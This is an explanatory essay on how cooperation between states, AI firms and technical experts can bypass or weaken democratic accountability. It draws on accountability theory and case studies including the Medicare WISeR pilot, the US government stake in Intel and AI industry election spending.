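# How Alliances of States, AI Firms and Technical Experts Can Weaken Democratic Accountability

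## Democratic accountability and what it means to bypass it

Democratic accountability is the duty of people who hold public power to tell the public, elected bodies and courts what they do, to explain it, and to face consequences for it. Unelected people make most public decisions. Legislators hand work to ministries and agencies, which hire companies, which rely on engineers and, increasingly, on artificial intelligence (AI). This is delegation as long as the elected body can still check the work and take the task back. It becomes a bypass when someone makes a decision that an elected body is entitled to make or review, and that body cannot see, question or reverse it.

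One way to bypass democratic accountability is through an alliance, meaning sustained cooperation in which state institutions, firms and technical experts each supply what the others need. Technical experts are engineers, economists, scientists and planners whose influence comes from specialist knowledge rather than election. Governments, AI companies and these experts now cooperate on economic growth, crises and rivalry with other countries. Critics fear that they settle matters among themselves before a legislature hears of them.

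AI is already part of ordinary government work. *AI and Democracy* (George and Klaus, 2026) cites a 2024 Ernst & Young survey in which 64 percent of US federal employees reported using an AI application daily or several times a week. It also describes American AI as largely private, with immense power held by a few Silicon Valley firms. In a 2025 survey of Californians, only 4 percent said AI had significantly improved their access to government services, and 37 percent said they did not know.

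### An actor and a forum

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens complained that the word "accountability" had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He proposed a narrower meaning, a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor can be an official, a ministry or an agency, and the forum can be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor informs the forum about its conduct and gives its reasons. The forum can then question the information and the conduct. It then passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences such as a fine, a veto, resignation or a ruined reputation.

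Bovens requires only that punishment be possible, not that it occur, because without that possibility the actor is merely supplying information. The actor must also have an obligation to come forward. Bovens lets that obligation be informal or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. This is a weakness in the definition, since an actor can usually drop a duty it imposed on itself, and it is a problem for voluntary agreements on AI.

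The definition excludes several things that people often call accountability. Transparency helps a forum, but publishing documents does not oblige any particular body to read them. Consultation takes place before a decision and ends without a judgment. Control is broader than accountability, because a budget or a direct order can steer an agency without anyone having to justify anything. The definition also does not require a forum to impose penalties itself. Audit offices and ombudsmen can rarely enforce their findings, so parliament puts pressure on the minister, who puts pressure on the head of the agency.

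The political scientist Staffan Lindberg, who counted well over 100 subtypes and usages of the term, objects that defining accountability in terms of an actor and a forum reinvents an old idea and blurs accountability with other limits on an actor's freedom. His objection would be fair if the definition required only a "relation", but it has less force against the full set of conditions. A shortage of money, for example, also constrains an agency but doesn't give anyone the right to demand its reasons.

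### Vertical, horizontal and diagonal accountability

Political scientists also sort accountability by direction. In *Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova, 2020), vertical accountability ties a government to its citizens through elections and parties. Horizontal accountability ties the executive to institutions of roughly equal standing, such as legislatures, courts and audit offices. Diagonal accountability comes from the press, civil society and active citizens, who uncover and spread information. Journalists cannot dismiss a minister they expose, so diagonal accountability works only if voters, legislators or judges act on what they learn.

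Vertical, horizontal and diagonal accountability usually go together. Across 177 polities between 1900 and 2016, Lührmann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between vertical and horizontal accountability, and of 0.83 and 0.82 between diagonal accountability and the other two. The pattern is looser where accountability is weak overall. Iran in 2016 scored low overall but had comparatively strong oversight bodies, while Bangladesh had weak oversight bodies but a fairly powerful civil society. Horizontal institutions also take longer to develop after a change of regime. The high correlations therefore don't rule out a country having real elections but weak oversight.

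Guillermo O'Donnell, an Argentine political scientist who had earlier developed a theory of military-technocratic regimes, wrote *Horizontal Accountability in New Democracies* (1998) with such countries in mind. He argued that horizontal accountability needs state agencies with the legal power, will and practical ability to act against possibly unlawful conduct elsewhere in the state. He added that these agencies can rarely do this alone, since an auditor's finding, for example, normally needs the backing of a court or legislature.

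O'Donnell also described a "delegative" view of democracy, in which voters choose an executive that governs as it sees fit until the next election and treats independent powers as a nuisance. Delegation ordinarily means nearly the opposite, because the body that delegates keeps checking. Most of the officials he had talked to over the years were not crooks. They believed they were serving some common good and treated formal rules as hurdles to get around. He admits that this was undisciplined fieldwork, and it concerned new democracies. But his point that people can evade oversight in good faith also applies to alliances between governments and firms.

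More oversight does not always make a government more democratic. In *On ‘Horizontal’ and ‘Vertical’ Accountability in Present-Day Latin America*, Couso (2017) saw some countries drifting towards a "government of the judges", where heavy use of courts came at the expense of accountability to voters. A court can correct an agency and still leave the elected legislature with no say. The definition of a bypass therefore depends on what elected bodies can do, not on whether any check exists.

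### From voters to a contractor's software

Bovens describes parliamentary democracy as a chain of delegation in which voters delegate to representatives, representatives to a cabinet, and ministers to civil servants or more or less independent bodies. Accountability runs in the opposite direction, so each middle link is an actor that answers to the link above it and a forum that holds the link below it to account. When an agency buys services, it adds a contractor to the chain, and legislators can normally hold that contractor to account only through the agency.

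An AI-assisted scheme in Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has all of these links. Congress writes Medicare's law and approves its funding, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), an agency under the president, runs it. On 1 January 2026 CMS began a six-year pilot in six states called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR). Doctors there must get approval in advance for services such as nerve stimulator implants and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis, or face a review of the claim before Medicare pays. The pilot aims to cut useless care. National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) gives an estimate that Medicare spent $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022.

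Six private companies use AI to help handle the requests. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that they can earn a share of the savings when a request does not end in a paid claim. But CMS requires a human clinician to review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

Congress's oversight of the agency failed first. CMS published its notice of the pilot on 1 July 2025, according to the Senate Finance Committee's resolution of disapproval (2026). The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send new rules to both chambers before they take effect. In December 2025, with the pilot weeks from starting, four senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to decide quickly whether the notice was a rule (Senate Finance Committee background paper, 2026). On 12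 May 2026 GAO concluded that it was, because it placed new requirements on Medicare providers. The pilot had by then been running for more than four months.

Further down, the agency was acting as a forum, but out of public view. Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials. Hanson reports that the public could not read those letters until 27 October, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had sued for them.

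At the bottom of the chain, it can be hard to identify who is responsible for a decision, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Suppose the reviewers wrongly refuse a patient an implant. The software may have flagged the request, a clinician signed the refusal, the company set the clinician's workload, and CMS wrote the payment terms. Forums often respond by holding the whole organisation responsible, as CMS did when it demanded corrective action from the companies. This is practical, but the patient still does not learn whose judgement failed.

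### Seeing, questioning, reversing

Whether a decision like this one is delegation or bypass depends on whether an elected body can see it, question it and reverse it. These criteria follow the stages of account-giving, with the elected body as the forum.

Accountability for WISeR was mixed. Congress could read the public notice but did not get the formal submission that would have started its review before the pilot began. Members could still ask questions, and *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that Democrats wrote to CMS in June asking for more data. Because they were in the minority, their letter could not compel a response.

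Congress did get a chance to reverse the pilot. The GAO opinion opened a 60-day window for forcing votes on repeal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Democrats ramp up efforts to repeal Medicare prior authorization pilot*. The Senate rejected repeal along party lines on 16 July, as Olsen (2026) reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*. The vote was 50 to 46, according to *'Their Goal Is to Destroy Medicare'* in Common Dreams, an openly progressive outlet. In June, the House Appropriations Committee had adopted an amendment to deny the pilot federal funds, which binds CMS only if it becomes law.

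From July onwards, WISeR looks like delegation rather than a bypass, because a Senate majority chose to leave it alone. From January to May, however, CMS had a rule in force without the review that the Congressional Review Act gives Congress. Representative Greg Landsman, a sponsor of the repeal, says in HEALTH CARE un-covered's *[Had WISeR] Gone Through Congress, it Would Not Have Passed* that Congress would have refused the scheme. Perhaps so, but the Act only requires an agency to submit a rule, which then stands unless both chambers vote it down and the president signs, or two thirds of each chamber override a veto. Reversal was therefore possible but very difficult, since a president will seldom sign away his own administration's programme.

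An independent central bank is the standard example of delegation that remains democratically accountable. Parliament gave the Bank of England control of interest rates by statute in 1998, but the government sets the inflation target, so the goal remains a political choice. The Bank publishes minutes of its rate decisions, a parliamentary committee questions the people who make them, and the governor must write an open letter to the finance minister when inflation strays more than one percentage point from the target. In extreme economic circumstances, the Treasury can direct monetary policy for a time, but needs the approval of both Houses to continue. Members of Parliament cannot change next month's interest rate, but they can change the Bank's mandate, which is the kind of reversal that matters for a body with statutory powers.

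*The Self-Restraining State*, a collection on accountability in new democracies, discusses central banks alongside courts and corruption control as restraints on government that are themselves part of the state. Some of these bodies are more open to scrutiny than others. American law, for instance, bars the Government Accountability Office from auditing the Federal Reserve's deliberations on monetary policy.

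### When the checks weaken lawfully

The three questions apply to one decision at a time, and a patient government can satisfy them at every step while making them useless. Nancy Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, calls this process executive aggrandisement, in which elected leaders use legal channels to weaken the checks on their power one after another. In an executive coup, by contrast, an elected leader suspends the constitution. Bermeo counts five executive coups in the 1990s and only one in a democracy, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013. Aggrandisement is slower and more common. Each change is either put to some kind of vote or decreed by a freely elected official, so the government can claim a mandate for it.

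Turkey is her fullest example. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won the 2002 election and passed more than 500 laws in its first two years. A 2004 change to the penal code allowed prosecutors to charge journalists over subjects the state considered controversial. Constitutional amendments approved by referendum in 2010 let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. In 2014 the justice minister gained direct power over appointments to the council that governs the judiciary, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts. Business ties also helped, because many media outlets belonged to holding companies that depended on government contracts. During the Gezi Park protests of 2013, more than eighty journalists lost their jobs.

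In Ecuador, 82 percent of voters endorsed President Rafael Correa's plan for a constitutional assembly, which then sent Congress into permanent recess and took over its legislative work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, saw clear signs of aggrandisement in the United States under Donald Trump's second presidency. George and Klaus report 88 democracies and 91 autocracies worldwide, the first time in twenty years that autocracies have outnumbered democracies.

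A bypass takes a decision away from a parliament or court that still works, while aggrandisement disables the parliament or court itself. O'Donnell's version of horizontal accountability offers little protection against aggrandisement, because it concerns unlawful acts and a government with a loyal majority can change the law first. The Turkish parliament could see, question and reverse each of the bills before it. The harm appears in later decisions, such as the intelligence agency's collection of data, which a new law allowed without a judge's permission or review. The three questions therefore need to be asked again after every change to the oversight bodies.

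### The case for insulation

Speed and expertise are good reasons to keep some decisions at a distance from elected politicians. A bank run can be over in hours, but a legislature needs days or weeks to pass a bill. Judging the trial data for a new drug takes training that few legislators have.

The most developed argument for delegating decisions to unelected officials concerns credible commitment, and economists have worked it out for inflation. Suppose inflation at a rate π gives a government a loss of (a/2)π², but the government gains b(π − πᵉ) in extra jobs and output when inflation exceeds πᵉ, the rate workers and firms expected when they set wages and prices. Once wages and prices are set, the government's best choice is π = b/a. Workers and firms can work this out too, so they expect b/a from the start. Inflation then brings no extra jobs or output, and the country bears a loss of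 b²/(2a). A government could avoid this loss by binding itself to zero inflation, for example by handing control of interest rates to a central bank that has a fixed goal and whose officials have secure tenure.

A drawback is that reversal has to be slow, because nobody would believe the bank's commitment if politicians could overrule it whenever they liked. But reversal can still be possible, and the argument gives no reason for secrecy. Inflation expectations fall only if workers and firms know the bank's goal and can watch the bank pursue it. An unpublished understanding between a ministry and a company does not create this kind of commitment.

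Likewise, the need for speed can justify acting before a review, but not avoiding one afterwards. Expertise can settle how to reach a goal, but not how many wrongly refused operations a given saving is worth. The argument from expertise also assumes that the experts have no stake in the answer, but the companies in WISeR can earn more when Medicare does not pay. Taken far enough, the argument supports technocracy, which is rule by people chosen for their expertise and justified by results rather than consent. O'Donnell warned that devotion to public duty, once separated from democracy and individual rights, degenerates into paternalistic rule by a self-righteous elite.

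None of these arguments applies to a decision that skips a review the law already provides. CMS published its WISeR notice six months before the pilot began, so it had ample time to send the notice to Congress.

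## What governments, AI firms and technical experts gain from working together

In the WISeR pilot, CMS wanted savings it could not easily find by itself, and six companies wanted a share of them. Most alliances between governments and AI firms rest on a similar exchange, and both sides can see a legislature's questions as a delay.

In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) sort dealings between states and companies by which side acts and whether the act strengthens or weakens the other. A company weakens a state when it threatens to move abroad to escape a law, and a state weakens companies when it fines them, as the European Union can under its Digital Services Act. A state strengthens companies with subsidies or lighter rules, and companies strengthen a state by supplying surveillance tools or weapons or by growing its economy. Singh and Reuel criticize most writers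 for seeing only the conflicts, although a government and a company may oppose each other on one issue and help each other on another.

The framework has no measure of power, so it cannot show who gains more from a deal. It also treats the state as a single actor, which is a bigger problem for studying accountability. A ministry that buys surveillance software becomes stronger, but the parliament that is supposed to check it may become weaker. The framework does not include technical experts as a party.

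### What each partner brings

Governments bring money, contracts and sometimes data. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 provided about $52 billion in incentives for chipmaking, and Intel became its largest beneficiary, according to the Los Angeles Times commentary *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026). Contracts give a company steady income and a customer it can point to when selling to others. They may also give it access to data. For example, a police force that buys facial recognition holds footage and identity records that the seller could use to improve its product, if the contract allows it.

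AI firms depend more on electricity and land than earlier software companies did. Singh and Reuel cite a forecast that data centres worldwide will use about 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, more than double what they use now. A government that can connect a company to the grid sooner can also threaten to disconnect it. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for AI data centres.

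A government can protect its AI companies without spending much. US export controls on advanced chips hold back Chinese competitors of American AI companies. At home, the Trump administration revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, and Google and OpenAI asked it to relax copyright limits on the material they use to train models.

In return, companies bring economic growth, which governments can come to depend on. Technology made up 17.7 percent of Singapore's economy in 2024, and Singh and Reuel suggest that firms could deter strict oversight there just by hinting that they might leave. Companies also supply administrative and military capacity. Singh and Reuel's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose models are already used in hundreds of products and government services and in mass surveillance systems. DeepSeek also gave the Chinese government prestige, because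 officials could present its success as proof that American export controls had failed.

Companies sometimes help pay for government programmes. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026) that in October 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker AMD together put more than $1 billion into the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's AI science programme. The government was then cutting federal research budgets and expected to add only $100 million. Congress steers research largely through the budget, so it has less say over a programme that gets about ten times as much money from companies as from the Treasury.

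Technical experts supply plans, since few ministers know how much computing power a research network needs or what a chip plant should achieve by its third year. They also bring legitimacy, because a plan from scientists looks like a finding rather than a political choice. China's State Council, the country's cabinet, set up an expert committee to develop ethical norms for AI. In return, experts get research money, influence and, increasingly, computing power. The Genesis plans include $100 million in computing credits for researchers.

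Experts also move between government and AI companies. Paul Christiano led safety research at OpenAI and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to HotNews.ro's *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională*. Michael Kratsios went from US chief technology officer to Scale AI, a company that sells training data and testing, and then back to the White House as director of its science office. These moves give governments knowledge they could hardly afford otherwise. But an official who may want a job at a company has a reason not to offend it. Even so, moving between the two does not prove that someone has taken the industry's side. Christiano, for example, is among those who warn that humans could lose control of AI.

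### What purchases do in China

The exchange can also reinforce itself. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of facial recognition in China, argues that autocracy and innovation can strengthen each other only if the technology helps the ruler stay in power and the ruler's purchases lead to innovation beyond the products the ruler wants.

The four economists catalogued 9,267 instances of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports and examined nearly 3 million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog. Local authorities bought more facial recognition after unrest in their area. That alone is weak evidence that unrest led to the purchases, since a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more police cameras. So the economists also used the weather, which affects whether people gather outdoors but has no obvious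 effect on what police order. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology.

Beraja and colleagues then tracked the companies that sold to the government. Those companies went on to develop more software, for commercial customers as well as for the government, and became more likely to export. Companies without contracts suffered no detectable harm. They conclude only that their results "suggest the possibility" of sustained AI innovation under the Chinese regime. The evidence supports little more than that, because news reports miss protests that censors hide, and the contracts cover one technology in one country without competitive elections. Still, neither of the two conditions requires an autocrat. An elected executive could buy tools of control that its legislature has never discussed, and the sellers could grow from the sales.

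Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, think that this picture makes the Chinese state look too commanding. They read corporate constitutions, procurement contracts and policy documents, with case studies of companies such as Baidu, Tencent and Huawei, and describe the state in three roles:

- As an investor, it usually holds a minority of the shares and exerts influence through board seats and preferred shares, while the founders often continue to run the company.
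- As a regulator, it sets goals centrally and leaves local governments to win companies over with subsidies, tax breaks and grants. The companies help to shape the rules.
- As a buyer, it restricts what companies may do with government data, so they often rely on public, synthetic or proprietary data instead.

Cheng and Lim say that they did not try to quantify outcomes and cannot see every channel of influence. Their findings therefore correct *AI-tocracy* less than they seem to, since police purchases can reduce protest and help the seller whether the state commands the company or merely rewards it. Their strongest challenge is to the idea that free access to government records explains Chinese companies' progress. They conclude that the collaboration is "not necessarily autocratic". That may be true of how the state and companies work together, but outsiders find it harder to trace influence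 through incentives and board seats than through a published order, and no freely elected body checks either.

### The state as shareholder

The United States has recently become a shareholder too. Under President Biden, Intel won up to $7.865 billion in CHIPS Act grants, which it would receive as it finished buildings or reached production targets. By August 2025 it had received $2.2 billion. On 7 August President Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign because of his ties to China, and four days later the two men met. On 18 August a Commerce Department lawyer called Intel's chief financial officer about a deal for shares and warned him against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He added that the directors could say no, but that rejection would have consequences he could not predict. Intel signed the deal on 22 August. The lawyer's words come from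 court documents obtained by WIRED and described in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026).

Intel announced that the government would buy 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, at $20.47 each. The $8.9 billion price came from money Intel had already won, including $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for national security. The government took no board seat and no right to inside information, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The two sides scrapped the terms that let the government reclaim some of the first $2.2 billion in CHIPS grants or share in profits. Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* reports that they also dropped the project milestones for the remaining $5.7 billion.

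An Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued in March 2026 to undo the deal, which he calls extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the directors did negotiate and got the money sooner. Their claim about negotiation has some support. In its term sheet, the government sought warrants, or rights to buy shares later at a fixed price, over a further 9.9 percent of Intel, but the final deal gave it warrants over 5 percent. The government can use them only if Intel's share of its own manufacturing business falls below 51 percent. The Commerce Department argues that the CHIPS Act lets it choose the terms of its funding agreements. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

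Whatever the court decides about the directors, Congress had approved incentives for building factories, and the department turned them into a shareholding without a new vote. Congress could read the terms once Intel had signed them and could still pass a law to undo them. The warning to the directors became public only through the lawsuit.

The administration made more such deals after Intel. By late October 2026 it had announced 43 deals for shares or warrants, costing around $30 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Analysts in the article say that many of the deal structures have "untested legal authority", and one complains that the portfolio has many dealmakers but no chief investment officer.

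The US government may next take stakes in frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. On 5 June 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately pitching government ownership to officials well before that. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, reports that Altman's idea became more specific in July. Under it, each leading AI company would give 5 percent of its equity to US sovereign funds, which are state-owned investment funds.

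A source told Reuters that month that Anthropic had held no such talks, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. In an interview with TIME in the autumn, Trump ruled out nationalising the leading laboratories but said "I might" when asked about buying shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. As of early December, no reports indicated a signed deal with either company.

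Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in shares, on the stock of the largest AI companies. The public would gain voting rights and seats on company boards. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, adds that an independent commission would manage the fund and could block decisions that hurt the public. By one estimate, the fund would hold about $7 trillion and pay an initial dividend of 5 percent, or about $1,000 for each person in the country.

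The bill has not passed and lapses when the current Congress ends in January. In a Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and demanded a pause on advanced AI. Democrats won both chambers in November, but their 56 Senate seats fall short of the 60 votes that most bills need, and Trump could veto anything that passed.

### Owner and regulator at once

A government that owns part of a company loses money when it regulates that company strictly. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raised this problem as soon as the proposal became public. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in the autumn, so a 5 percent stake would be worth $70 billion. If a new safety rule cut the company's value by a tenth, or $140 billion, but spared the public $200 billion in harm, it would be worth having. However, the government would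 lose $7 billion on its shares with a 5 percent stake, and $70 billion with Sanders's 50 percent. Nobody's accounts would record the avoided harm, because it never happened.

Taxes already create some of this conflict. If OpenAI one day paid the full 21 percent federal tax on its profits, the same rule would cost the Treasury roughly $37 billion in tax over the years. A 5 percent stake therefore adds fairly little to the general temptation to go easy on companies.

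Favouritism is a more serious worry. If a competition ruling moved $140 billion in value from OpenAI to its rivals, tax receipts would stay about the same, but the government would lose $7 billion on its shares. Altman's version, with equal stakes in every leading company, would remove much of that bias. It would not help a start-up outside the arrangement, which would be regulated by a government that owned shares in its leading competitors.

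Parts of this conflict already exist. The Commerce Department holds the Intel shares and also decides which chips American companies may export. Each $1 rise in Intel's share price adds $433 million to the value of the full stake, which was worth $61.7 billion on 30 June and $27.1 billion on 1 December. In June, Trump announced that Intel would work with Apple to make chips in the United States and pointed out how much the government's stake had gained, according to CBS News' *Intel shares leap after Trump says it's working with Apple*.

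The government has also arranged to take a share of the revenue from some of the sales it licenses. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to give it 15 percent of revenue from selling one chip to China and later 25 percent for a more powerful one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lawsuit alleges Trump strong-armed Intel*. An official who refuses a licence on security grounds now also turns down government revenue. By May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

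Sanders argues the opposite, that companies would be easier to regulate if the public held half of their shares. A regulator usually has to find a breach of some rule before it can act, whereas a director is present when the company decides whether to release a model, and a large shareholder can vote against a plan just because it looks dangerous. In the example above, the owner of half of OpenAI would stand to lose $70 billion from the safety rule, but could impose much the same restraint without any rule.

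The outcome then depends on who votes the public's shares and whom they answer to. Norway's oil fund publishes its shareholder votes, and the government reports on the fund to parliament every year. The fund invests only abroad, so Norway rarely has to regulate the companies it owns shares in. If an American fund held shares in American AI companies, the government would be regulating companies it partly owned. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, warned in June that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that was already under way. His worry is fair if a president controls the shares, but much weaker if a commission votes them in public and has to explain its decisions to Congress. The Intel deal is a poor model in either case, because it gave the government a financial stake without an owner's access to information or freedom to vote as it chooses.

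### Close ties and discipline

Close ties between officials and companies can help a government develop an industry. In *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), the sociologist Peter Evans compared how the governments of Brazil, India and South Korea built up computer industries, and asked why South Korea's did best. He concluded that officials need dense ties to companies ("embeddedness") to know what industry can do and to get their plans carried out. They also need independence ("autonomy"), which comes from recruitment on merit, long careers and loyalty to the service. Without that independence, close ties lead to capture, where a public body comes to serve the companies it should oversee.

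The practical test of a state's autonomy is whether it can withdraw help from a company that does not deliver, as South Korea's planners could. The Intel deal does badly on this test because the government gave up milestones and claw-back terms, the usual tools for disciplining a subsidised company, in exchange for shares. The government had power over Intel, since a phone call helped it secure a tenth of the company, but it used that power to get the shares and then had fewer ways to make Intel build anything.

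Evans was explaining industrial growth rather than democracy, and officials could discipline companies very effectively without ever telling parliament how. In his last chapter he suggests that a state could extend its ties beyond business to groups such as organised workers, citing Austria and the Indian state of Kerala. More people could then see what the partners are doing, although this would not give an elected body the right to stop them.

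### What splits the partners

Cautious AI companies fear losing ground to their rivals. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds its own successors and said Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that other companies attacked the idea at once. OpenAI's leaders wrote the same day that shared standards were essential to keep careful companies from falling behind. The next day Amazon released a large new model that anyone can download. A company cannot impose a speed limit on its rivals, so companies that want one have to turn to the government, and a binding limit would ordinarily need a law. Rivalry can therefore bring the legislature back into a matter that the partners might otherwise have settled privately.

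Companies also have disputes with the government. Trump has rejected the executives' calls to slow down, citing competition with China. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or to control weapons, and the White House moved to exclude it from federal work.

Public disputes like these give information to people who can act on it.

The affair angered members of both parties. The Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee had published the department's chip licensing records on 19 November, and five Democratic senators demanded to know why the president had intervened. Democrats will run the committees from January and will then be able to compel such answers, whereas they could only request them from CMS about WISeR.

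## How industry money and lobbying shape what legislatures decide

Even after a legislature regains control of an AI question from an alliance, companies can also influence what it decides. They spend money on elections, lobby, hire former officials, supply draft laws and warn that they may invest elsewhere. None of this in itself bypasses the legislature, because legislators still vote. The danger is that companies capture the legislature, which will then leave its powers unused.

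### Why a small group outspends a large one

People who share an interest often fail to act on it. The American economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Everyone in a group benefits from a law that serves its interest, whether or not they helped to pass it, so each member has a reason to leave the work to others. A self-interested member will pay only if Δp × S > c, where c is the cost, S is what the member stands to gain or lose, and Δp is how much the payment changes the probability that the group gets its way.

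Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $2 billion each and save 200 million adults $100 each. The public would gain $20 billion, twice what the companies would lose. Suppose each $1 million of campaigning, on either side, changes the rule's chance of passing by 0.12 percentage points. A company that spends $1 million opposing the rule saves $2.4 million on average. An adult who gives $10 to support it can expect to gain about a ten-thousandth of a cent. Spending $1 million to support the rule would gain the public $24 million on average, but hardly anyone has a personal reason to contribute.

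Large groups do sometimes organise. Olson pointed out that unions and professional associations offer members private benefits, such as insurance or a journal, and pay for lobbying out of the dues. A group can also succeed if one member has enough at stake to pay for everybody. The American campaign for AI regulation in 2026 depended heavily on a few rich donors of this kind.

### How companies reach legislators

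Since 2010, when the US Supreme Court decided *Citizens United v. FEC*, companies and rich individuals have been able to spend without limit on American elections. They usually give to a super PAC, a committee that can raise any sum but may not donate to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them. Some also give to nonprofits that don't have to name their donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a case study by a group that wants to limit such spending, counts more than $180 million from AI companies and a few executives and investors before the midterms. Their model is Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which punishes candidates who favour strict rules and helps friendly candidates in both parties.

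Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which suggests that their main job isn't to change minds. The political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff explained this in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006). A legislator has a small staff and many subjects to cover, so a lobbyist who supplies research, arguments and vote counts lets an ally do more on the lobbyist's issue. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, and few offices can study them all. AI companies know the most about their own models, so even an honest legislator may have to rely on them.

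Companies can also supply the wording of a law. Japan Today's *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say* (2026) reports that the journalism cooperative Investigate Europe found the EU had copied industry proposals into rules letting data centres keep their environmental impact secret. The EU denied it. Matching text is stronger evidence of influence than a meeting, though officials may copy a sentence because they already wanted the policy.

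Former officials bring personal connections to lobbying. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen studied American lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue fell by about 24 percent, although they knew as much about policy as before. Clients had therefore been paying partly for access to the senator. AI investors also hire people with connections. The venture capitalist Ron Conway, who wants to improve relations between the industry and Democrats, recruited Jay Carney, President Obama's former press secretary, for a new policy group.

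A company may not need to lobby if a government depends on its investment. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom called this the "privileged position" of business. Managers decide how many people to hire and where to build, but voters blame the government when jobs disappear. Officials cannot order companies to invest, so they offer inducements and avoid laws that might discourage investment. Sam Altman openly made such a threat in May 2023, when he said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. He withdrew the remark within days, and the EU adopted the Act the following year. This kind of influence is usually harder to see, because a legislator who expects companies to react this way may never propose the law.

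### Leading the Future and its opponents

Leading the Future, the largest industry network in the 2026 elections, started in August 2025 and wanted light federal rules in place of state AI laws. Its main donors were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, along with the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the Brockmans gave $25 million and that Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in 2025.

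The network's size depends on which money is counted. It announced $140 million in commitments, but Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026) reports from federal filings that the main committee had received about $76 million by 14 October. The committee had paid out $52 million, including $47 million to other committees, so adding up every committee's payments would count the same dollars twice. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that the network spent at least $54 million on elections. One affiliate, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans.

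Voters would have struggled to tell what the money was for. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for having "fought back against MAGA", and another praised Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior". Neither slogan concerned AI. The network also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

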